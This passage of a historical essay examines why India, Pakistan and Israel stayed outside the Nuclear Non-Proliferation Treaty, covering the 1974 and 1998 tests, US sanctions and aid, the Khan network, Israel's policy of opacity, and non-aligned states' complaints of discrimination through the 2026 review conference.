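Historians also disagree about how far India had gone towards a bomb. An article in The National Interest, an American magazine, attributes a hawkish note from about 1968 to Haksar and treats it as important evidence of India's nuclear policy. The historian Yogesh Joshi disputes this in *Waiting for the Bomb* (2017). He thinks the note was probably part of an unknown author's book manuscript that ended up in Haksar's files. Joshi also found that the foreign ministry's leaders had rejected a similar proposal from one of their diplomats, and that the atomic energy department had argued against a strategic nuclear force in a secret memo.

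The evidence best fits a government that had not decided to build a bomb but would not give up the option for a treaty it thought unfair. The nuclear powers never offered the halt to weapons production that Trivedi demanded, so we cannot know whether the treaty's unfairness or the wish to keep the option mattered more to India.

### The "peaceful" explosion of 1974

India exploded a nuclear device under the desert of Rajasthan on 18 May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had provided the reactor's heavy water, which slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. Both supply agreements had weak safeguards, and neither specified whether an explosion could count as a peaceful use.

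In the 1956 agreement on heavy water, India promised to use the water for researching and using atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". In 1970 American diplomats told India that peaceful purposes did not include explosives of any kind. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning about plutonium from CIRUS, the Canadian reactor. India rejected the American interpretation. On the day of the test, David Schneider, the senior American diplomat in New Delhi, reviewed the record in a cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974). He wrote that Washington had "a problem" with the Indian government if the plutonium came from CIRUS. But he found no deception in India's public statements, which had mentioned only that studies were under way.

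Others have judged India more harshly. In 2006, Joseph Cirincione, an American campaigner against proliferation, accused it of cheating on its promise to Canada, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. The wording of the agreements gave India a legal argument, but six years before the test its own ambassador had told the prime minister that the distinction behind it had no scientific basis. If India had been a party to the NPT, the explosion would clearly have violated Article II, which bans all nuclear explosive devices.

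Gandhi's government had agreed in principle by late 1971 to develop a nuclear device, according to the political scientist George Perkovich, cited in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). Work on the components began in spring 1972, and Gandhi approved final preparations that September. In December 1971, India had defeated Pakistan in a war in which Washington favoured Pakistan. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's adviser, had also visited Beijing in secret that year, which suggested that India could not count on American help against China. American diplomats thought that prestige and a gloomy mood in India mattered too. *The Imagined Arsenal*, a study of Indian decisions in 1973–76, describes a continuing debate over whether the test was part of a long-term weapons strategy.

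The device was not a practical weapon. It took about two years to assemble, and only a transport aircraft could have carried it, according to Gaurav Kampani, a proliferation researcher, in *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence* (1998). But Indian scientists began making plutonium cores for further devices soon afterwards.

Canada stopped supplying India with fuel and equipment, and the Soviet Union took its place. The main exporters now wanted common terms that a buyer could not interpret as India had. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it had not joined the NPT. Under guidelines that the IAEA published in 1978, a buyer had to accept safeguards on its imports and promise not to use those imports in any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose.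 The group did not make comprehensive safeguards a general condition of supply until 1992.

### From the test-ban treaty to the tests of 1998

India did not test again for 24 years, but it built weapons. Rajiv Gandhi, Indira Gandhi's son and successor, authorised them in 1988, and by 1990 India had a secret arsenal, according to accounts that Kampani collected after the 1998 tests.

In 1994 India still enthusiastically supported a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. Dinshaw Mistry, a political scientist, traces its change of mind in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998). In May 1995 the members of the NPT extended it permanently without setting a date for disarmament, and India demanded that the test-ban treaty set one instead. India also wanted the treaty to ban laboratory experiments that could help the nuclear powers improve their weapons without a nuclear explosion. It got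 neither, and on 20 June 1996 it announced that it would not sign.

The dispute then turned to when the treaty would take effect. One draft required ratification by 37 states, including India, that hosted certain monitoring facilities. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network, which would have taken it off the list. Two days later the chair of the talks produced a new draft that required ratification by 44 states with nuclear reactors, again including India. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan insisted on including every state able to test. Pakistan argued that no country could accept restraint if its rival remained free to test.

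India objected that the clause took away its free choice and might lead to sanctions. The chair answered that the clause created no duties for a country outside the treaty, and the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, assured India in writing that the United States did not read it as allowing sanctions. Singh later argued that the clause broke the rule that a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent, but the chair and Christopher were right on the law. The clause gave India the power to hold up the treaty for everyone else. India's political complaint was stronger, because the sponsors had added the clause after India had announced its refusal and tried to step aside.

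India blocked the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Geneva, where decisions required consensus, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, and only Bhutan and Libya sided with India. India declared that it would never sign "this unequal Treaty, not now, not later". Mistry attributes much of India's harder position to the 1996 election and the weak coalition that followed. No Indian party supported the treaty, and no government wanted to appear weak on sovereignty.

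The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took office in March 1998 at the head of another coalition. It had promised to review nuclear policy and "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". India exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee declared the country a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistan announced its own tests on 28 and 30 May.

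### The argument against "nuclear apartheid"

Singh published his defence of the tests that autumn in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the five nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons because they believed deterrence worked, and asked why it should not also work for India. Thomas Graham, a former acting head of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already given a practical answer in *South Asia and the Future of Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). India and Pakistan had fought three wars, had no satellites to warn of an attack, and were so close together that a missile could land before anyone detected it. Graham wrote that even the superpowers had needed luck to avoid an accidental launch, and that if the world accepted six or seven nuclear-weapon states, it would have no ground for refusing the eightieth.

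These are good reasons to want fewer nuclear-armed states, but they do not refute the charge that the five are inconsistent. Graham partly conceded this by urging the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals to 1,000 warheads each and all five to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

Singh also argued that the permanent extension of the NPT had made five countries' arsenals legitimate for ever, leaving India no choice but to arm openly. Graham replied that the treaty merely recognised how many nuclear powers existed when governments negotiated it, which was "a matter of historical circumstance, not special privilege". The five still had a duty to pursue disarmament. Singh's point may help explain why India tested when it did, but it cannot explain why India had stayed out, since the treaty it refused in 1968 had a term of only 25 years.

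The most urgent part of Singh's case concerned India's safety. China, a nuclear power on India's border, had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. Most other countries, he wrote, either had nuclear weapons or were protected by an ally that did, and only Africa and southern Asia had neither. He exaggerated, because he counted all the countries in NATO's Partnership for Peace as protected, though the programme did not guarantee their defence. Sweden, which was neutral, had also renounced nuclear weapons without an ally to protect it.

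Kampani goes further, arguing that India already had a secret deterrent, so the tests did not create one, and that the threats it faced had not grown. China and India had agreed to set aside their border dispute, and India had moved some troops away from the frontier. After the tests, Indian diplomats worked harder to win recognition as a nuclear power than to reduce the danger through talks with China or Pakistan. Kampani concludes that the BJP wanted a nationalist cause that could win it a majority, and that weapons scientists wanted prestige and money. This account explains the timing of the tests better than Singh's does, but it is less convincing about the arsenal itself, which earlier governments of a different party had built in secret, largely out of fear of their neighbours.

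Singh's claim that India had shown restraint and broken no treaty is mostly sound. India waited 24 years between tests and belonged to neither the NPT nor the test-ban treaty. Graham argued that it had still violated a global norm, but a norm that most states accept does not legally bind a state that has always rejected it. The main point against Singh's claim is Canada's complaint about the 1974 test.

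Singh concluded from these claims that the world applied two standards of national security, one with nuclear deterrence and one without, and he called this "nuclear apartheid". He saw disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone as the fair alternatives. Some of the sharpest criticism came from within India. The journalist Praful Bidwai, in *India has shot itself in the head* (1998), pointed out that Vajpayee had cited China and Pakistan, not an unequal nuclear order, when he explained the tests to President Bill Clinton. Bidwai wrote that India had adopted nuclear deterrence after calling it immoral and ineffective for half a century. A politician from the opposition Congress party complained that India could no longer credibly demand disarmament as a condition of signing.

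The comparison with apartheid is weak in one important respect. Black South Africans had no choice about their status, whereas nearly all the non-nuclear-weapon states had accepted theirs by joining the treaty, including South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs before it joined. The comparison fits India better than most countries, because the treaty's members treated India as a non-nuclear-weapon state without its consent and restricted their trade with it accordingly. But India responded by claiming the status of a nuclear-weapon state, which did nothing for the countries that would still be without it.

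### Condemnation and sanctions

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 1172 on 6 June 1998. It condemned the tests by India and Pakistan, demanded that they conduct no more, and urged both countries to join the NPT. It also called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, not to deploy any, and to stop producing fissile material for bombs. It encouraged other governments to block exports that could help either programme. The resolution set no deadline and imposed no sanctions.

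Individual governments imposed the sanctions. American law, which used the NPT's definition of a non-nuclear-weapon state, required Clinton to punish any such state that exploded a nuclear device. He had to end most economic aid, arms sales and government export credits, and oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank. Japan, a major donor to both India and Pakistan, froze new loans and most grants.

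Graham wanted sanctions to continue until India and Pakistan agreed not to deploy nuclear weapons, signed the test-ban treaty and negotiated an end to the production of fissile material for bombs. He doubted that sanctions alone would be enough, and suggested considering India for a permanent seat on the Security Council if it gave up its weapons.

The pressure did not last long. In July 1998 the US Congress exempted credits for food exports, which mattered to American farmers. In October it allowed the president to waive many of the other penalties, and Clinton began doing so that year. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions over the tests in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan. Japan lifted its own sanctions the following month. India and Pakistan had stopped testing, but neither had signed the test-ban treaty or given up its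 nuclear weapons.

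## How Pakistan and Israel stayed outside, 1960s–2026

Pakistan's main objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty was that India had not joined it. In *Call from Chagai & Pokhran*, a book defending Pakistan's nuclear tests, Ishtiaq Ahmad writes that until 1998 Pakistani governments called the treaty discriminatory but were willing to sign if India signed first. He writes that Pakistan never wanted the bomb for power or prestige, so it could accept unequal terms as long as India did too.

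Pakistan risked little by making the offer, because India was never likely to sign. But India also turned down more modest proposals, including one for the two countries to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. In spring 1979 American diplomats tried to arrange "mutual restraint" between India and Pakistan. India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, said that if he found Pakistan ready to test a bomb he would act at once "to smash it", according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010).

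### From defeat in 1971 to the centrifuge

In the war of December 1971 with India, Pakistan lost its eastern half, which became Bangladesh. Soon afterwards its new president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons. Defeat by India's conventional forces is a better explanation for his decision than India's first nuclear test. The test cannot have been the original reason because it took place in 1974, more than two years after he decided.

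In 1973 Bhutto began negotiating with a French firm for a plant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. American intelligence concentrated on this route and largely overlooked uranium enrichment. Meanwhile, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole plans for gas centrifuges from Urenco, a European enrichment company, in the Netherlands. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the lighter atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. Thousands of these machines working in sequence can produce material for a bomb.

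Many centrifuge parts also have civilian uses, so Khan's agents could order them from ordinary companies. The Dutch suspected him of spying in 1975 and may have had the best chance to stop him. British officials later learned that his agents wanted inverters, which supply the high-frequency current that centrifuges need, but they acted too late to keep Pakistan from getting them. Pakistan soon learned to make its own.

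In 1978 American diplomats asked Pakistan to promise not to separate plutonium. Its foreign minister, Agha Shahi, replied that no country would accept such a demand and that Pakistan had an "unfettered right to do what it wishes". He was right that the NPT did not bind Pakistan, but the United States was free to stop giving it aid.

### American aid and the war in Afghanistan

The US Congress had passed laws that cut off aid to countries seeking nuclear weapons. Three of these laws, each named after a senator, affected Pakistan.

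| Law | What triggers it | When it affected Pakistan | How the United States relaxed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment (1976) | Importing enrichment technology without comprehensive safeguards | April 1979 | Congress set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| Pressler amendment (1985) | The president's failure to certify each year that Pakistan has no nuclear device and that aid makes one less likely | October 1990 | Congress exempted most economic aid in 1995; President George W. Bush waived the rest in 2001 |
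| Glenn amendment (1977, extended in 1994) | Trade in plutonium-separation technology; since 1994, also a nuclear explosion by a non-nuclear-weapon state | May 1998 | Partial waivers from 1998, and a full one in 2001 |

President Jimmy Carter cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment programme. His envoy Gerard Smith asked Britain, France, the Netherlands and West Germany to take a harder line, but found "little enthusiasm". After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, the United States needed Pakistan as a base for helping the Afghan resistance. By 8 January 1980 the White House was completing a new aid package. The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists a "workaround" to the Symington amendment among the package's aims.

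Carter offered Pakistan $400 million. Its military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed this as "peanuts" and asked for more money and a guarantee against attack by India. He got more money in 1981, when Congress, under President Ronald Reagan, approved $3.2 billion over several years, according to Dawn's *Islamabad's PNE gossip*. American officials also justified the package as a way to restrain Pakistan's nuclear program, hoping that a more secure Pakistan would decide it could do without the bomb, according to Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*.

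In December 1982, Reagan told Zia that Pakistan must not assemble or test a nuclear device, pass on the technology, violate international safeguards or separate plutonium outside them, the National Security Archive reports. These limits did not cover uranium enrichment. By 1984, intelligence reports indicated that Pakistan would soon be able to make bombs from enriched uranium, and officials saw a "stark choice" between tolerating this and ending the security relationship. That September, in a letter published in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015), Reagan asked Zia not to enrich uranium beyond five per cent, a level suitable for power stations but not for bombs. Kenneth Adelman, head of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an explicit threat to end aid, but Reagan warned only that higher enrichment would have the same "implications" for the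 relationship as crossing the earlier limits.

Zia replied in November that Pakistan did not intend to make a nuclear device. He did not mention the five per cent limit, and he doubted the value of "unilateral gestures" when India would not accept mutual inspections. The aid continued. In 1987 American agents arrested another Pakistani on smuggling charges, and Adelman again urged cutting the aid, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

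The Pressler amendment began as a way to keep aid flowing to Pakistan, though it is often remembered there as a punishment. A historian at the University of Lahore explains its origins in Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler*. In March 1984 a Senate committee adopted a stricter text, which would have stopped military aid unless the president certified that Pakistan was neither developing nor acquiring a nuclear device. A week later the committee voted 9 to 8 for a version that required him to certify only that Pakistan did not possess one. State Department lawyers argued that a country lacking even one essential component did not possess a device. American officials told Pakistan in advance that the president would certify this for as long as the aid package lasted.

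Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H.W. Bush could not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and most US aid stopped, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000). Pakistan's programme had advanced by then, so certification was harder for Bush to justify than it had been for Reagan, but the Soviet withdrawal also gave him much less reason to certify.

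The pattern repeated with the sanctions over the 1998 tests, which the United States waived without any new nuclear concession from Pakistan. George W. Bush waived all three laws at once in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001). Congress had given the president this authority, with no time limit, by the end of 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*.

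### The Khan network

In July 1979 analysts at the CIA speculated that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq. They were right about Libya. From the late 1980s Khan's purchasing network also sold, and it had three known state customers:

- Iran bought centrifuge drawings and components, the starting point of its enrichment programme.
- Libya bought centrifuges, uranium gas to feed them and a design for a warhead.
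- North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time of the exposure.

In October 2003 German and Italian authorities intercepted a ship taking centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and handed over what it had bought. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without the government's approval. Musharraf pardoned him, but Khan remained under house arrest until 2009. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. Khan later withdrew the confession, and historians still disagree about how much the army knew.

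All three buyers belonged to the NPT when they began dealing with Khan and had to account to inspectors for their nuclear material. Pakistan was not a member, so the treaty did not require it to stop the sales. Even as a member, it would have had only limited duties as a seller, because Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states.

The UN Security Council tried to close part of this gap in April 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires all states to control sensitive exports and outlaw the supply of such weapons to private groups. Pakistan had a seat on the Council and supported the resolution after securing changes to the draft. According to *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published by the Pakistan Mission to the UN, Pakistan welcomed the word "henceforth", which made clear that the rules did not apply to past events.

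Pakistan tightened its export laws, and it began supporting nuclear trade controls after the scandal, according to Hibbs (2024) in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* The United States did not sanction the Pakistani government, and in 2004 it designated Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes it easier to buy American arms.

### What Pakistan wants now

Pakistan no longer offers to join if India does. In 1998, Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif said that India's tests had made the non-proliferation treaties irrelevant to Pakistan. In its statement on resolution 1540, Pakistan said that the NPT did not "accommodate the reality that Pakistan is a nuclear weapons state".

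Pakistan still wants the treaty's civil benefits. In October 2026 a Pakistani diplomat, Syed Atif Raza, told the UN General Assembly that all countries must keep their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for equitable, non-discriminatory civil nuclear cooperation at UN* (2026). The phrase comes from Article IV, which recognises that right for parties to the treaty. Pakistan's weapons facilities are not under IAEA safeguards, but Raza said its six power reactors, which China supplied, all were.

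Pakistan also opposes negotiations on a treaty that would ban only the future production of fissile material for weapons. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, Bilal Ahmad (2025) called such a ban a "non-starter" because it would leave existing stocks untouched, and said the proposals were "cost-free" for the countries making them. The Conference on Disarmament, where the talks would take place, works by consensus, so Pakistan can block them. In 2025 Pakistan rejected the Shannon mandate, the agreed basis for such talks since 1995, saying that it had "outlived its utility".

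In 1967 India's V.C. Trivedi demanded that the nuclear powers stop producing weapons. Pakistan now argues that stopping production would be unfair, because it would preserve the lead of countries that started earlier. This argument is more than an excuse, since Egypt, an NPT member without nuclear weapons, also wants a treaty that covers existing stocks, according to a 2025 United Nations transcript. But the deadlock also lets Pakistan keep producing. Kristensen and Korda estimate that Pakistan has only about 20 fewer warheads than India, which makes the gap it complains of look smaller, though India has more material that it could turn into weapons.

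### Visits to Dimona

Israel built its reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help from the late 1950s. President Kennedy pressed Israel to let American scientists visit, and they did so about once a year during the 1960s. Israel treated them as guests rather than inspectors and controlled what they saw. They never found the underground plant that separated plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, described it to a British newspaper in 1986, and Israel imprisoned him for 18 years.

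At the end of 1967, the State Department's Near East bureau still believed that Israel had not started a dedicated weapons programme. Israel had a nuclear device by then, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). After the last visit, in July 1969, the American team reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination. Some members also blamed their own government, which they thought was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort".

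### The understanding of 1969

Since 1965 Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Israel wanted to buy American F-4 Phantom jets, and Paul Warnke, a Pentagon official, was trying to link the sale to the NPT. He asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what "introduce" meant. Rabin's personal view was that a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing one or publicly acknowledging that it had them. Warnke thought that having all the parts was enough. President Johnson told Warnke to drop the matter, and the two governments completed the sale, each keeping its own interpretation.

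Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and soon instructed officials not to press other countries to join the NPT. Senior officials nonetheless spent that spring and summer debating whether to make an exception and press Israel (Burr and Cohen, 2014). The State Department and the Pentagon agreed that Israel should sign the treaty and stop its programme, but the State Department wanted to begin with persuasion, while the Pentagon wanted strong pressure from the start. The Pentagon's deputy head, David Packard, warned that failing to apply such pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

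Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was willing to consider using the Phantoms as leverage. But he also wrote in a draft memo that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and that Washington's real aim might be close to keeping an Israeli bomb from becoming an established international fact. Nixon refused to hold back the jets, so American officials had nothing to threaten Rabin with when they questioned him on 29 July.

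Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. Neither country's archives appear to hold a record of what they agreed. Later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test, declare or otherwise reveal nuclear weapons, and that Nixon stopped pressing her in return. In October Rabin told Kissinger that Israel would not become a nuclear power and would decide about the NPT after its election. Kissinger advised Nixon that if Israel privately assured the United States that it was a non-nuclear-weapon state, it would in effect be accepting the treaty's main obligation.

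That interpretation was generous, since Rabin's definition allowed Israel to build bombs as long as it kept them hidden. On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of Nixon's conversation with Meir, Israel had "no intention to sign the NPT". The White House ended the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, and in June some of them were still trying to arrange another.

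### How neither confirming nor denying works

The policy depends on both Israel only repeating its 1965 promise and American officials not saying publicly what they know. When a congressman asked the State Department about the programme in 1975, US intelligence was convinced that Israel had the bomb. The department declined to express the same certainty, partly because a leaked statement would have "profoundly negative political repercussions" in the Middle East.

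Staying silent gives Israel much of the deterrent value of a known arsenal, because its neighbours assume that the weapons exist. Because Israel has not officially admitted to having them, Arab governments face less pressure at home to match them, and Washington faces less pressure to act. Israel also enforces this silence on its politicians. In November 2023 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended a minister from cabinet meetings after the minister called a nuclear strike on Gaza "one of the possibilities".

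Pakistan followed a similar policy until 1998. In 1984 the American senator John Glenn told its nuclear officials that they were acting like Israel, developing weapons but "stopping short of testing". The policy was harder for Pakistan to maintain, because its main rival, India, tested openly and Pakistani politicians felt they had to respond.

Israel does not mention an arsenal when it officially explains why it stays out of the treaty. Its representatives say the treaty has failed in the Middle East, where Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all joined it and then violated their obligations, and that a zone free of nuclear weapons can come only after peace and mutual recognition. The complaint about enforcement has some merit. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had at last entered restricted sites in Syria after nearly two decades, The Express Tribune reported. But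 Israel decided to stay out in 1970, before any of these violations came to light, so they cannot have been its original reason.

The Arab states complain that they gave up nuclear weapons while a neighbour kept its own with American help. According to a White House memo from about spring 1969, quoted by Israel National News, all Arab countries except Algeria and Saudi Arabia had already signed the NPT. Egypt at first refused to ratify unless Israel joined, much as Pakistan waited for India, but it dropped the condition in 1981 and got nothing from Israel in return. Arab governments now sponsor a yearly UN resolution calling on Israel to join the treaty and accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. According to the UN transcript, Switzerland objected in 2025 that the resolution singles out one state. But Israel is the only country in the region that has never joined.

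### What each holdout paid and gained

| | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear trade | Canada stopped supplies after 1974; most other exporters did by 1992; reopened in 2008 | Largely closed, except with China | Largely closed; it has no nuclear power stations |
| Aid and sanctions | American and Japanese sanctions in 1998, lifted by 2001 | American aid cut in 1979 and 1990; further sanctions in 1998; all waived by 2001 | No lasting cut in American aid over its weapons |
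| Diplomatic standing | Condemned by the Security Council in 1998, later courted as a partner against China | Condemned in 1998, and again after the Khan affair | Yearly criticism at the UN |

Staying outside the treaty hurt Pakistan the most. It lost American aid for most of the 1990s, and it has no counterpart to India's waiver. It is not isolated, though. In October 2026 its UN ambassador described a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, both NPT members, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks* (2026). Israel has suffered least, as it receives about $3.8 billion a year in American military aid and has never depended on nuclear energy.

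It is harder to measure how much security the three gained. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973 although it had the bomb, and India struck targets in Pakistan in May 2025, so nuclear weapons do not prevent all attacks. They may have kept these wars limited, and Pakistan has not suffered another defeat on the scale of 1971, but nobody can show what would have happened without the weapons.

Great-power protection explains the penalties these countries faced better than it explains their decisions to build nuclear weapons. Pakistan is the clearest case. American treatment of it changed with events in Afghanistan, but its programme continued throughout, even after the United States cut off aid in 1979 and 1990. Protection does not fully explain the penalties either. The American law that imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998 has not applied to Israel, because Israel has never acknowledged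 a test. India suffered relatively little in 1998, even though it had no formal ally.

A great power can also use its protection to stop a programme. The Carter administration made a long and largely successful effort to curb Taiwan's nuclear weapons work, according to the National Security Archive. Taiwan depended on the United States for its security, and American officials were prepared to exploit that. Israel also depended on American arms in 1969, but Nixon chose not to use them as leverage.

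West Germany and Japan joined the treaty with an American promise to defend them. Pakistan's Zia asked for a guarantee against India but never received one, and Israel had no defence treaty with the United States. The United States instead gave both countries weapons, money and relief from penalties, which made it easier for them to keep their nuclear programmes but didn't remove the fear that had led them to start.

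## The charge of discrimination and the permanent extension, 1970–1995

Most governments that disliked the treaty's two classes of states joined it anyway and argued their case as members, mainly at the review conferences, which began in 1975. Many of them worked through the Non-Aligned Movement.

At the first conference, Mexico and other developing countries proposed protocols that linked disarmament to the treaty's growth. Once the treaty had 100 parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would stop underground nuclear tests for ten years. The two superpowers would also halve the limits on missiles and bombers that they had just negotiated. The treaty was already close to 100 parties, with 97 at the end of 1975, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2019* (2020) from the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. The three nuclear powers refused. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 ended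 without a joint declaration, largely because the nuclear powers would not agree to end testing.

### Six complaints

The Non-Aligned Movement's charge of discrimination combines six complaints, and the treaty's text supports some of them much better than others. The movement listed its demands just before the 1995 conference in its *Letter dated 17 April 1995* (1995). For the 2026 conference it prepared working papers, including *Safeguards* (2025) and *Verification* (2025). Uganda then spoke for the group in the opening debate (*Statement by the Republic of Uganda*, 2026). Indonesia followed with two speeches, one on safeguards and the other on peaceful uses, both titled *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026).

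| Complaint | Demand in April 1995 | Demand in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal rights | Regular reviews "leading to the total elimination of nuclear weapons" | No "indefinite possession" of arsenals; an end to the sharing of nuclear weapons with allies |
| Unkept disarmament promises | A programme to eliminate nuclear weapons "within a time-bound framework" | A convention with a phased programme and a "specified framework of time" |
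| One-sided inspection | IAEA safeguards on "all nuclear activities and facilities" | Comprehensive safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states |
| Export controls | "Full and unimpeded access" to peaceful nuclear technology | An end to "undue restrictions", including those set by exporters' groups |
| Missing security assurances | A legally binding instrument, with both positive and negative assurances | Negative assurances that are unconditional, irrevocable and legally binding |
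| Tolerance of states outside | "All efforts" to bring every state into the treaty | Entry of the four non-parties as non-nuclear-weapon states; until then, no nuclear trade with them unless they accept comprehensive safeguards |

Indian officials had called the treaty system "apartheid" since the late 1960s, according to *Think Again* (Perkovich, 1998). The non-aligned parties make a narrower claim about unequal rights. They argue that non-proliferation "derives its legitimacy" from the larger aim of disarmament, so the five nuclear-weapon states may keep their special status only while they work to end it. They do not ask to be allowed nuclear weapons. The usual reply, which Graham gave India, is that the treaty recorded how many nuclear powers existed at the time. The treaty's text does not make the two classes permanent, which supports the non-aligned parties, but it also sets no date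 for ending them.

The movement also says that American bombs in Europe violate Articles I and II in both peace and war. WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a bulletin from a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that NATO members answered in 2026 that other parties had always accepted the arrangement and that it kept European allies from wanting their own bombs. American custody of the bombs in peacetime fits the wording of Article I. The claim that other parties had always accepted the arrangement is overstated, since Moscow only stayed silent in 1967 and the non-aligned parties object now.

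The movement calls the modernisation of nuclear forces a new arms race and "a clear violation of Article VI". WILPF reported that France told the 2026 conference it fully complied with its disarmament obligations, and in the same speech mentioned an "upward adjustment" to its arsenal. The United States said it had tried in good faith to engage Russia and China. Another common reply is that the international climate does not favour disarmament. Brazil's delegate answered that political decisions can change that climate.

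Article VI requires negotiations in good faith, but it does not mention modernisation or forbid a state to add warheads. The movement therefore has a stronger case on negotiations than on modernisation or new warheads. New START has lapsed without a successor, and the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* urged the five to begin negotiations by the end of the year. A government whose offer of talks is refused has some defence, though not all five can use that defence at the same time.

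Sweden and India had complained about one-sided inspection before the treaty was finished. The movement now wants comprehensive safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states for three purposes: to check that the five are not passing on weapons, to provide baseline data for disarmament, and to stop them from helping countries outside the treaty. The five point to the civil facilities they have voluntarily opened to inspection. They can also argue that safeguards exist to detect the diversion of material to weapons, and that checking for this makes little sense in a country that may lawfully have them. These purposes partly answer that objection, but Article III(1) requires inspection only in non-nuclear-weapon states, so the movement is asking for a new obligation.

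The movement is also less keen on inspections in its own member countries. In the same paper on safeguards, it insists that voluntary measures must not become legal obligations, which would rule out making the additional protocol compulsory. It argues that its members have already renounced the bomb and should not have to accept more obligations while the five nuclear-weapon states accept so few.

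The complaint about export controls grew after the main exporters began setting rules in London without consulting their customers. The Non-Aligned Movement claims a "sovereign right" to the whole civil fuel cycle, including uranium enrichment, and objects to "non inclusive" export control groups. One such group, the Zangger Committee, told the 2026 review conference that its work helps to interpret Article III(2), the treaty's rule on exports, and that earlier conferences had repeatedly noted its role. South Africa belongs to both the committee and the movement. SIPRI (2025) describes a long-running disagreement among the treaty's members over how the right to civil technology relates to the aim of preventing proliferation.

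Both sides can quote the treaty. Article IV calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of technology, and Article III(3) requires that safeguards not hamper economic development. But neither article obliges an exporter to sell a particular item, and the right to nuclear energy depends on compliance with Articles I and II. An exporter can easily justify refusing an enrichment plant to a country that inspectors suspect, but refusing one to every newcomer, however good its record, is harder to reconcile with Article IV.

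The nuclear powers gave their fullest reply on security assurances six days before the 1995 conference opened. On 11 April the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 984, which took note of promises by all five not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty. China's promise had no conditions. The other four made an exception for a state that joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies. These were political promises, which a government can withdraw. The treaty contains no security assurances, so the five are not breaking it by refusing to make their promises binding.

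The sixth complaint, about states outside the treaty, began with African governments that resented South Africa's absence in 1968 and Arab governments that resented Israel's. In 2026 the movement said it was "deeply concerned" that some of these states could obtain nuclear materials and expertise, in particular from "some nuclear-weapon States". The five reply that they too want every country to join, and all of them voted in 1998 for resolution 1172, which urged India and Pakistan to do so. The movement overstates the law when it says the treaty itself contains a "total and complete prohibition" on nuclear transfers to states that have neither joined nor accepted safeguards on their facilities. The ban on sales without comprehensive safeguards comes from the exporters' rules and from a political commitment the treaty's members made in 1995, not from Article III(2).

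### Divisions inside the movement

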